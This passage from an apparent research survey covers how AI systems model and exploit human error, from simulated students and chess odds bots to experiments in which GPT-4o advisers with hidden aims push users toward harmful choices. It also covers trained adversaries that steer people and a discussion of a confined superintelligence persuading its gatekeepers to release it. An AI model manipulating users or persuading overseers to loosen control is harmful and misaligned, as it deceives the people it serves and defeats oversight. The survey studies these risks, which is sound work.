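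Balog and Bakken tried a simple limit based on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Their simulated pupil reads the text, writes down at most four facts, and then has to answer from those facts without the text. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this reduced the gap between the simulated and real average scores from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1, and the spread of scores became much more realistic.

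The simulated pupils still often struggled with different questions from real pupils. Question difficulty for the two groups had a correlation of 0.30, hardly better than the 0.29 without the limit. The correlation between the two halves of the real pupils was 0.895. Even random guessing reached 0.41, presumably because some question formats are harder for guessers and children alike. Letting the simulated pupil see the question first and pick out two relevant facts raised the correlation to 0.45, but its average score was then 23.8 points from the real pupils' average.

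Keeping random facts worked about as well overall as keeping the most important ones, so the improvement came from how few facts the simulated pupil had. Balog and Bakken do not claim that it reads or forgets as a child does.

#### A second model as supervisor

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, simulate human users with two models. A base model writes several possible replies, because base models write more like people, and an assistant chooses one without rewriting it. Assistants make unnatural users when they write the replies themselves. In one conversation, the simulated user had a private list of ten wishes for a day out. When greeted, the real person just said they were fine, while the assistant immediately asked for places that were Covid-friendly and had outdoor seating.

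Base models also have more knowledge than most people. Kang and colleagues say these models reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people do. They propose that the second model estimate how likely the simulated person is to know a given fact or method. It would let the first model use the knowledge with that probability, and otherwise make it try again without it. The researchers are still exploring this idea and have not published results.

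Such a system would need to remember its decisions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a pupil knows that absolute values are never negative. If the supervisor decided afresh on each of five questions, the simulated pupil would have only about a 17% chance of knowing the fact every time or never knowing it, whereas a real pupil would usually be more consistent. The supervisor's estimates would also have to be accurate, and Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that models misjudge which questions students find difficult.

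### Understanding an error and acting it out

The simulated students that abandoned an error after irrelevant comments could often explain the misconception behind the error. In one version of the experiment, Do and colleagues had the models explain their wrong answer in a sentence before the teacher commented. The models had to infer the misconception from the answer, and several of them, especially the stronger ones, wrote coherent explanations that matched it, according to GPT-4o-mini. They still abandoned the error after the teacher commented. Yeltekin also found that Opus 5, given a question and a wrong answer, correctly described the misconception in its own words 86.7% of the time and picked it from a list of 30 96.7% of the time.

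The main difficulty with a specific misconception therefore seems to be acting it out consistently, but this is probably not the only difficulty. GPT-4.1 failed to find the wrong answer that matched the misconception on a third of the Eedi questions, even though it had a description of the misconception and nobody pressed it to change its mind. Some descriptions may have been too vague to identify one answer, but GPT-4.1 may also have had trouble working out what answer a false rule would produce.

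Models have more trouble representing which mistakes a given group of people will make, and on which questions. With limited memory, Balog and Bakken's simulated pupils made about the right number of errors, but not on the right questions. Records of real pupils' answers would help more with this than making models better at playing the role of a pupil.

More capable models were worse at playing a typical ten-year-old, but the best ones were very good at applying a misconception described in their instructions. The same may be true of much more capable systems, though nobody has yet tested whether a frontier model given a misconception will keep applying it when a teacher makes an irrelevant comment.

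A system could exploit a misconception without staying in character, by predicting what a victim would believe and then using its full abilities. Failure to stay in character matters more to people who test AI tutors on simulated students. Nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's simulated students corrected themselves whatever the teacher said, so a tutor that misdiagnosed all of them would still look excellent.

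## Chess: predicting and exploiting the mistakes of weaker players

Chess programs, or engines, have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, so they show how a system far more capable than people in one area can deal with human mistakes. Mistakes in chess are also unusually easy to measure. Both players want to win, so an observer doesn't have to infer their goals, and a strong engine can estimate a player's chance of winning before and after each move. Researchers in this field call a move a blunder if it lowers that chance by at least 10 percentage points. Lichess, a free chess website, has records of more than a billion games, including the players' ratings and the time spent on each move.

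Ratings predict results. If one player is rated d points above another, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%. The average Lichess player is rated around 1500. On the separate scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, international masters are around 2400 and the best grandmasters are above 2700.

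### Predicting human moves

Weakening a strong chess engine did not make it better at predicting weak players' moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested 15 versions of Stockfish, the leading engine, with limits on how far ahead they could search. The versions chose the same move as the human player between 33% and 41% of the time, and the strongest version best predicted even fairly weak players.

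Leela Chess Zero is an engine that learns by playing against itself. Researchers weakened it by using copies from earlier in its training. The most accurate copy matched 46% of human moves, but each copy predicted beginners' moves about as well as experts' moves.

These engines probably fail because their mistakes differ from those of weak human players. An engine that searches two moves ahead detects everything within those two moves, including the undefended piece that a beginner would miss, but overlooks a slower threat that an average club player would recognise immediately.

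McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's own model, Maia, used a network like Leela's but was trained on human games to predict the move the person played, good or bad. They trained nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million games between players in that band. These versions matched 46% to 52% of players' moves, and each was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from. Letting Maia search ahead, which makes chess engines strong, reduced its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

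The nine versions of Maia could make inconsistent predictions, such as that players rated 1300 would find the right move, players rated 1400 would blunder, and players rated 1500 would find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single model that receives both players' ratings. In 27% of positions, the probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with 1% for the original Maia. It predicted 53.25% of human moves correctly, almost 2 points more than the best single version of Maia. Log loss fell from about 1.54 to 1.40 nats, so the model typically gave the human's move a probability of 25% instead of 21%.

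Newer models have improved on this mainly by using more information about the game. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared several models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes:

| Model | Moves predicted correctly | Uses earlier positions or moves? |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | Yes |
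| Allie | 55.9% | Yes |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | Yes |

Maia-2 was at a disadvantage here because it had trained on slower games. But game history does matter, since Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicted moves much better when it received the previous seven positions. *Otter* (2026) presents a model that also uses the time players spend on their moves. It reached 55.23% accuracy, compared with 47.61% for a version that received only the current position.

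Six years of work have therefore added about 5 points. Some of the remaining errors can't be eliminated, because the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position. A predictor can do better by learning about the individual player. According to *Matilda* (2026), an early attempt to tailor Maia to particular players improved its accuracy by 4 to 5 points but needed at least 5,000 games from each. The method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) starts from players with similar styles and needs only about 20 games.

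Monroe and colleagues also used their network design in Leela, which became more than 100 rating points stronger. They conclude that strength and human compatibility need not conflict. Leela and Maia-3 share this design but are separate networks, trained separately, and becoming a better player did not make Leela good at predicting people's moves.

### Predicting blunders

Good moves are easier to predict than bad ones, so a model can be accurate overall and still miss many errors. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore trained a separate network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder. On a test set where half the moves were blunders, its accuracy was 67.7% when given only the position. Adding the players' ratings, their remaining clock time and Stockfish's assessment of the position raised this to 71.7%.

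That accuracy would be less useful in a real game, where most moves are not blunders. If one move in 20 is a blunder and the network is right 71.7% of the time about both blunders and other moves, only about 12% of its warnings would come before an actual blunder. A coach who passed on every warning would soon annoy the pupil, but an opponent looking for a good moment to set a trap could tolerate many more false alarms.

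Blunders were easier to predict for groups of players. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, another network predicted whether over 10% of players had blundered, and it was right 76.9% of the time. The two tests are not directly comparable, because these positions were mostly from the beginning or end of a game, but averaging over many players should remove some of the noise.

### What a simulated weak player knows

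A model that plays like a beginner may still have the knowledge of an expert. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which the chess model Maia-2 blundered when set to a low rating but found the best move when set to a high one. They used simple classifiers to check whether its internal calculations contained 172 facts about the board, such as whether a particular piece was under threat. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, with hardly any difference between ratings.

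Retraining only the network's last layer, which turns the earlier layers' calculations into a move, raised Maia-2's share of best moves at settings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8%. Some improvement was to be expected, since the layer was trained on correct answers and the positions were chosen from those Maia-2 could already solve at its highest setting. But the last layer could not have produced the answers if the earlier layers had lost the necessary information.

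Tang and colleagues had found that Maia-2's internal estimate of which side was winning became less accurate at low ratings. But most of what Jiao and colleagues measured stayed intact, so Maia-2 seems to reproduce beginners' blunders while still representing information that beginners lack.

### The best reply and the likely reply

Predicting an opponent's mistakes helps an engine only if it takes them into account when choosing its own moves. Ordinary engines don't. They assume that the opponent will find the best reply, or close to it, so they value a move m by the reply r that leaves them worst off:

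value of m = min over r of v(m, r)

Here v(m, r) is the engine's chance of winning after that move and reply. An engine that plays for the likely reply instead takes an average over what the opponent might do:

value of m = Σ p(r | m) v(m, r)

where p(r | m) is the probability of each reply. These probabilities are a human model.

For example, suppose a losing engine can offer to exchange queens, which leaves it a 10% chance of winning whatever the opponent does, or set a trap. If the opponent finds the one good answer to the trap, the engine's chance falls to 5%, but after any other answer it rises to 50%. An ordinary engine assumes the opponent will find the best answer, so it exchanges queens. But if the opponent will find the answer 60% of the time, the trap gives the engine a 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23% chance of winning. The exchange is better only against an opponent who finds the answer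 more than 89% of the time.

This difference matters most in odds games, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. An engine without its queen loses against perfect replies, and an ordinary engine will often choose a tidy position in which it loses slowly.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured the effect. Leela's ordinary search examines possible continuations one at a time, and the longer it runs, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies. Joshi changed what happens on the opponent's turns. After a set number of visits to a position, his version fixes how often it considers each reply, even if one later turns out to be much the strongest. The engine continues to look deeper for itself while the imagined opponent stays fallible. These are its results without a queen against a fixed opponent:

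| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the engine eventually got worse at beating an imperfect opponent as it searched more. The percentages depend on the opponent, but Joshi reports that the method also raised the Leela odds bots' rating against people online by about 150 points.

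### Training an engine to expect mistakes

The volunteers behind the Leela odds bots began with a setting called Contempt, which makes the engine assume that its opponent is weaker. Contempt worked less well as the handicap grew. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the ordinary networks played especially badly without their bishops, as if the missing pieces were still on the board.

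The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the first, which learned from games between Leela without a knight and an engine that imitated strong human players. In the December 2025 forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who tunes and runs the bots, says that the human-like opponents were at first networks made by others, including versions of Maia, and that the team later trained its own. Each odds network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, but would have needed millions if the developers had not started from an existing strong network.

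Kolby Mcgowan, another developer, explained in the same thread that the two sides never swap colours in these training games, so the network learns to play at a disadvantage with one colour and to predict human moves for the other. Joshi's search models the opponent at that level and looks for moves that people are likely to miss. It still fails sometimes, and Mcgowan says that a long search eventually finds the replies that defeat its own tricks and stops trying them.

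The developers' posts describe two habits that result. The bots avoid forced exchanges, because each exchange makes the game simpler and the missing piece more important. They also keep the position difficult by creating complications or closing it up so that the opponent can't see how to make progress. A Lichess blog post, *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, adds that Leela chooses strange pawn structures because people have little experience of them. That explanation is based on a commentator's interpretation of some games. Training would favour any structure in which the human-like networks played badly, whether or not unfamiliarity was the reason.

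The human model seems to make a large difference. Marcogio9 reports that the specialised network, starting each game without one of its knights, beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses, a score of 83%. Komodo Dragon, a very strong conventional engine, had scored 33% in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. The comparison is imperfect because the opponents were different and the Lenderman match was unofficial.

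### Results by handicap and time

Two events show how the bots do against strong players at different time controls. At a chess club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, the bots faced 19 players, who were offered prize money that encouraged them to take the games seriously. Most games were at rook odds. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, Leela played blitz, with up to 12 games at once on one home computer.

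The other event was an online blitz challenge in early 2026, which Kaufman describes in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela started without its queen and the opponent without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games.

The table also includes matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, which Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. "3+2" means each player gets 3 minutes for the game plus 2 seconds per move.

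| Handicap | Opponents | Time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15+10 | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3+2 | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3+2 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 90+30 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen for knight | Mostly international masters | 3+0 or similar | Over 86% after 300 games |
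| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3+1 | Lost 14–20 |

More time helps people considerably. After the first 300 games of the blitz challenge, Kaufman allowed one extra second per move. Beating Leela usually took more than 70 moves, so players who started with 180 seconds now had about 250. He estimates that Leela's performance had been more than 100 rating points higher at the faster speeds. A 100-point advantage gives the stronger side an expected score of about 64%. Some of the change was due to practice, since most people played the slower games after gaining experience in the faster ones.

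At rook odds, Leela did much better in blitz than in classical chess. Its results corresponded to a rating of 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters but only 2321 in Jerusalem, where each player had at least an hour and a half. The two ratings are not directly comparable, because the opponents were different, many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers whose ratings may have lagged behind their strength, and Leela allowed weaker players early draws. The Leela Chess Zero project also points out that people are usually estimated to play around 500 points better at the slower speed. Most of the difference of almost 600 points could therefore come from people playing better when they have more time to think.

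More time did not remove the problem, however. Leela still scored 71% in Jerusalem, and it seldom won because of an obvious blunder. Players who started a rook ahead lost games with Lichess accuracy scores as high as 92%, and nobody won with less than 97%. *Queen for Knight challenge* (Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar mixture in blitz, where simple tactics decided some games and several small errors decided others.

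People also adapted. Xiong had a losing record on his first day but later won the prize. He said his many earlier games against the queen-odds bot had helped.

### From chess to superintelligence

Odds chess is an attractive analogy for a superintelligent system that starts with few resources and wins because its opponents make mistakes. It shows that a machine can use a general model of human error to beat experts who know what it is doing. The model doesn't have to be very accurate. Maia predicts only about half of people's moves, yet versions of it were good enough to serve as training opponents. If an opponent avoids a trap, the bot may lose nothing as long as it gets another chance, and a 70-move game offers many.

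Chess makes it unusually easy to learn how to exploit weaker players' mistakes. The rules never change, and winning is precisely defined. Developers can generate hundreds of thousands of practice games in which every trick soon succeeds or fails. A swindler trying to take over a company would have far fewer attempts to learn from and might be arrested after an early failure. Chess players also have to move when it is their turn, whereas people outside chess who are unsure what to do can often wait, ask a friend or walk away.

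Even in chess, a player with a large enough advantage can beat a much stronger opponent. Xiong won the blitz challenge, and Kaufman estimates that an international master would have an even chance at rook odds with classical time limits. Anyone who cites these games as evidence that intelligence overcomes every material disadvantage has to explain why the engine's limit would have no equivalent outside chess.

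In other ways chess is harder for the exploiter. Leela can exploit only one kind of mistake, a poor choice among legal moves by a player who can see the whole board. It can't lie about where the pieces are, flatter its opponent into resigning, or make him want something other than to win. Ordinary life offers all of these opportunities and others, such as contracts that people sign without reading. Hurrying people may work there too, as it does in blitz, though time pressure could affect persuasion quite differently.

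A company selling subscriptions to millions of users might also have advantages close to those of the odds bots, because it loses little when an attempt fails and sees results within minutes. The chess results are therefore better evidence about this kind of exploitation than about a plan that has to work the first time.

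## Experiments in which AI steers people's beliefs and choices

Leela's odds bots win by playing for the mistakes that a model of human players predicts. Researchers have tried the same approach on people doing tasks much simpler than chess. Others have measured how much chatbots can change people's opinions, purchases and donations. In the best-studied of these chatbot experiments, the AI's success doesn't seem to come from a model of human error.

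### An adversary that practises on simulated people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) presents a general method for finding and exploiting weaknesses in how people learn. The researchers first recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions, then trained a small neural network to predict each person's next action from what that person had done and seen so far. This "learner model" was trained to minimise log loss, so it is the simplest kind of human model.

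Next they froze the learner model and trained a second network, the adversary, against it. The adversary controlled what the simulated person saw or which actions were rewarded, and it earned points whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many for real volunteers. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks they still used the learner model, but only to track what each person did. The adversary used the model's running summary of that person to choose its next move.

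In the first task, volunteers repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary tried to get them to favour one square by deciding before each choice which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it couldn't simply reward one more often. The 157 volunteers chose the target square 70% of the time.

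The adversary did this mainly by controlling which rewards people noticed. It rewarded the target square heavily at first. Once a person had settled there, it used up the other square's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that square. Some simulated people would try the other square, get nothing, and go straight back to the target, and the adversary would put a reward on the other square just after they left.

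These tactics lost most of their influence when the adversary had the wrong model of its victim, as a comparison with Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, shows. An adversary trained against Q-learners got them to choose the target 73% of the time. The adversary trained for people got Q-learners to choose it only 55% of the time, and the one trained for Q-learners got simulated people to choose it only 58% of the time.

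The volunteers did not necessarily lose money. Someone who always chose the target square would collect 25 rewards, the same as the average for someone choosing at random. The task shows that a machine can use a model of human behavior to steer people, but not that it can make them worse off.

The second task measured errors directly. Volunteers had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared on about a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the individual. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make errors, but still spread them out. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that bunching them would have failed because people can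 stay alert for a short stretch.

In the third task, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send any part of them to a trustee. The researchers triple whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. Volunteers played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply later, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

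The researchers also trained an adversary to leave both players with equal earnings. If the investor sent 10 units, for example, this adversary returned about a third of the resulting 30, leaving each player with 20. The players' earnings were closer together than with the random or the greedy trustee. Both adversaries had practised against the same learner model, so the difference came from their goals, as it did with Gorman and Armstrong's video recommenders.

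*Learning to Lie* (2025) applied a similar method to teams of people with an AI assistant. The assistant made no attacks for 10 rounds, then tried to damage the team's decisions for the next 15. It planned its attacks using a machine-learned model of the team for 13 teams and a hand-built psychological model for the other 12. Both groups scored lower than expected from their first 10 rounds, but the drop was statistically significant only with the machine-learned model, which also did significantly more damage than the psychological one. This small study suggests that an attacker doesn't need a theory of how people think.

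### Advisers with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested what happens when an AI adviser has a hidden aim. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary decisions, either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend.

For every decision, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be harmful. The harmful purchases were a product that might not exist, one that cost more than the budget allowed, and one that looked cheap but required a subscription. The harmful responses to emotional problems were avoidance, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the four options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

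All three assistants were GPT-4o with different instructions. The neutral assistant had to act in the user's interest. The second had a hidden aim of earning points, with 100 for moving the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the best option. The third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

| Decisions | Assistant | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option |
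|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The preprint's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, but its effect sizes match the table.) Even with the neutral assistant, more than a quarter of financial decisions moved to a harmful option, so the hidden aim accounts for only about 33 of the 61 percentage points.

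PNAS published the study in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the hidden-aim assistants in the published version multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly 5 to 8, a shift of up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that people chose badly five to eight times more often, which would be a much larger effect. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of people would choose badly anyway, the odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by five gives 5 to 4, or about 56% of people, which is less than three times as many.

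The list of tactics made no clear difference to people's decisions, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. Without being asked about ulterior motives, 28.9% of those making financial decisions with the third assistant mentioned signs of one, compared with 13.2% for the second and none for the neutral one. Most people still called the assistants helpful, including 86.8% of those who discussed purchases with the second.

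The experiment can't show whether the assistants needed to understand people. Both hidden-aim assistants had the participant's personality scores and instructions to reason about that person's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses. Sabour and colleagues did not test a hidden-aim assistant without these instructions. Their results show only that a ready-made list of tactics added little to whatever GPT-4o could already do.

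A simpler explanation is misplaced trust. The products had no names or brands, so participants had little information beyond a short description and the advice of an assistant that appeared to be on their side. Someone cheated by an accountant hasn't necessarily reasoned badly, since relying on accountants usually works. Participants who trusted AI more made somewhat more harmful financial choices, though this weak association could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

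These choices cost the participants nothing. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* reports on a larger Google DeepMind experiment that used real money in some of its tests. The 10,101 participants, in the US, the UK and India, either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards. When the researchers told the model to manipulate people, 30.3% of its replies used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. When they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone, the share fell to 8.8%, though some people's beliefs still shifted.

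How often the model used such tactics did not reliably indicate how well it succeeded. It had the most influence on financial decisions and the least on health, where its safety training seems to have made its replies more cautious and repetitive. The results also differed between countries, mostly between India and the other two, so a rate measured in one place may not hold elsewhere.

### Out-persuading experts

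An AI adviser can influence people a great deal without being more persuasive than a good salesman. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants were not told whether the persuader was a human or one of several leading models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

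The next table shows how many points each group of people moved opinions compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how many more points AI moved opinions.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

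All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

Then 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but they moved opinions by only 1.0 point more than before, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

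The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.7 to 1.6. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and responded in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinions, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were very bad at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

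The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the quantity and speed of its information. The evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker, because the researchers changed length and speed together and did not vary the number of claims separately. Hackenburg and colleagues also cannot say why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular reader. Readers might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

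Only the last of these explanations is clearly about human error, and the AI could benefit from that error without modeling it. The researchers had instructed every model to persuade by providing information, which works well on people who are impressed by lists. If the AI had also been much better than the debaters at finding its partner's weak points, it should have kept some advantage when its messages were short and slow.

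Policy opinions also can't be scored as right or wrong, so a change of opinion doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. Someone who changes their mind after learning several true and relevant facts has responded reasonably.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p, more than three times the canvassers' effect. This ratio is less certain than the difference of 14.7p, because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5p to 11.6p.

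### Personal tailoring and model size

In the largest test of whether information about each person makes AI more persuasive, published in 2025 by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that the models moved opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, but that tailoring their replies to people's attitudes and demographics had little effect. If AI persuaded people mainly by exploiting their individual weaknesses, this tailoring should have helped a lot.

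In one 2025 study, larger models were more persuasive, but post-training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to pack its replies with facts, made more difference than its size. Another 2025 study, of elections in the US, Canada and Poland, also found that facts and evidence persuaded people. It found that talking to an AI changed people's preferences between candidates more than traditional video advertisements do.

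The failure of tailoring resembles Binz and colleagues' finding that personal details added almost nothing to predictions based on a person's earlier responses. Such details may reveal little about the mistakes a person makes. The adversary in the two-squares task had much better information because it tracked how each volunteer reacted to every reward. A salesman's list of a customer's past bad purchases would be closer to the adversary's data than to a campaign's record of her age and how she votes.

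All three assistants in the hidden-aims experiment received the personality scores, so nobody can tell from that study how much the scores helped.

### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Most of the effect on opinions faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers detectably affected donations. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points over human persuaders could still matter in a close election, but only if the AI reached enough voters.

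Simon emphasises the difficulty of reaching people. Researchers paid the participants in these studies to read what a chatbot wrote, while a campaign has to compete for people's attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful, but much smaller than the low cost of running a chatbot would suggest.

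Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. Their persuaders were also strangers, and they point out that AI might have no advantage over a friend or doctor whom the person already trusts. But some of the obstacles may be weaker than they look. Research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, and an assistant that people talk to every day might reinforce changes in their opinions before they fade. No experiment described here measured the same conversations both inside and outside the laboratory, so how much the effects shrink outside it is still a guess.

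AI persuasion may lose much less of its effect in shopping, because a customer who asks an assistant for a recommendation is already paying attention. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 2,012 people, who each chose an e-book to receive using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this study as evidence that AI can persuade people to make purchases. Because the sponsored books were selected at random, people who picked one did not necessarily choose worse. But a seller or scammer keeps the money even if the customer's enthusiasm fades within days.

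### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Simon expects two bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether people use it for good or ill. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. This is close to Elkus's argument about friction, and it doesn't depend on the persuader being stupid.

The expert-persuasion experiments also suggest a limit on how much a system can gain by adding information. An increase from about 12 claims to about 37 was associated with a gain of roughly 4 points. If tripling the number again produced another 4 points, that gain would require more than 100 claims, or nearly 6,000 words at the AI's usual length per claim. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take over 20 minutes, while the median conversation lasted 14. A superintelligent system that wrote faster would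 still be limited by its audience's reading speed. To do much better, it would have to choose its claims more cleverly or use a different method.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among the powers a superintelligent system might have, and considers whether a confined system could talk its human gatekeepers into letting it out. On this view, today's best persuaders are a poor guide to what is possible, because people have tried only a small fraction of the methods that might work on a human mind.

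Some evidence supports the idea that machines can find weaknesses people had not thought of. The adversary in the two-squares task practised against the learner model and learned, without being told, to hide rewards from people who had just switched sides. Researchers have also used machine vision models to compute subtle changes to pictures that make such models misidentify them. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that the same changes influence how people classify the pictures. But the effect is far smaller on people than on machines, and the study did not test whether anyone could make practical use of it.

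Both examples fall far short of talking a guard into opening a door, but they suggest that the disagreement is about how a system could learn that an untried method works. The two-squares adversary got simulated people to choose the target 76.4% of the time, but real people only 70%. The two groups of volunteers may have differed, but Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that an adversary can push people into situations unlike any in the original recordings, where the learner model's predictions become unreliable.

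A superintelligent persuader would face this problem whenever it tried something new, because it would have no record of how people respond. It might be able to predict their responses from everything else it knew about people, as Bostrom's view requires, and no experiment on present systems can rule that out. If it couldn't, it would have to experiment. Dezfouli and colleagues propose doing this in repeated rounds, each time testing the adversary on people and retraining the learner model on the results.

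The operator of a popular chatbot could run such rounds very quickly, since it has millions of conversations to learn from. The UK AI Security Institute does not let researchers share most of the transcripts from the expert-persuasion experiments, partly because transcripts marked with how far each person's opinion moved could be used to train more persuasive models. A confined system with a single gatekeeper would not have all those conversations to practice on, and a failed attempt might make the gatekeeper suspicious of the next one.

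## Experiments in which AI corrects people's errors

Quiz questions have correct answers, unlike questions about policy opinions, so a quiz can show whether a persuader left people better or worse informed.

### Good and bad advice in the same quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people each answer ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a human or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

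The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly.

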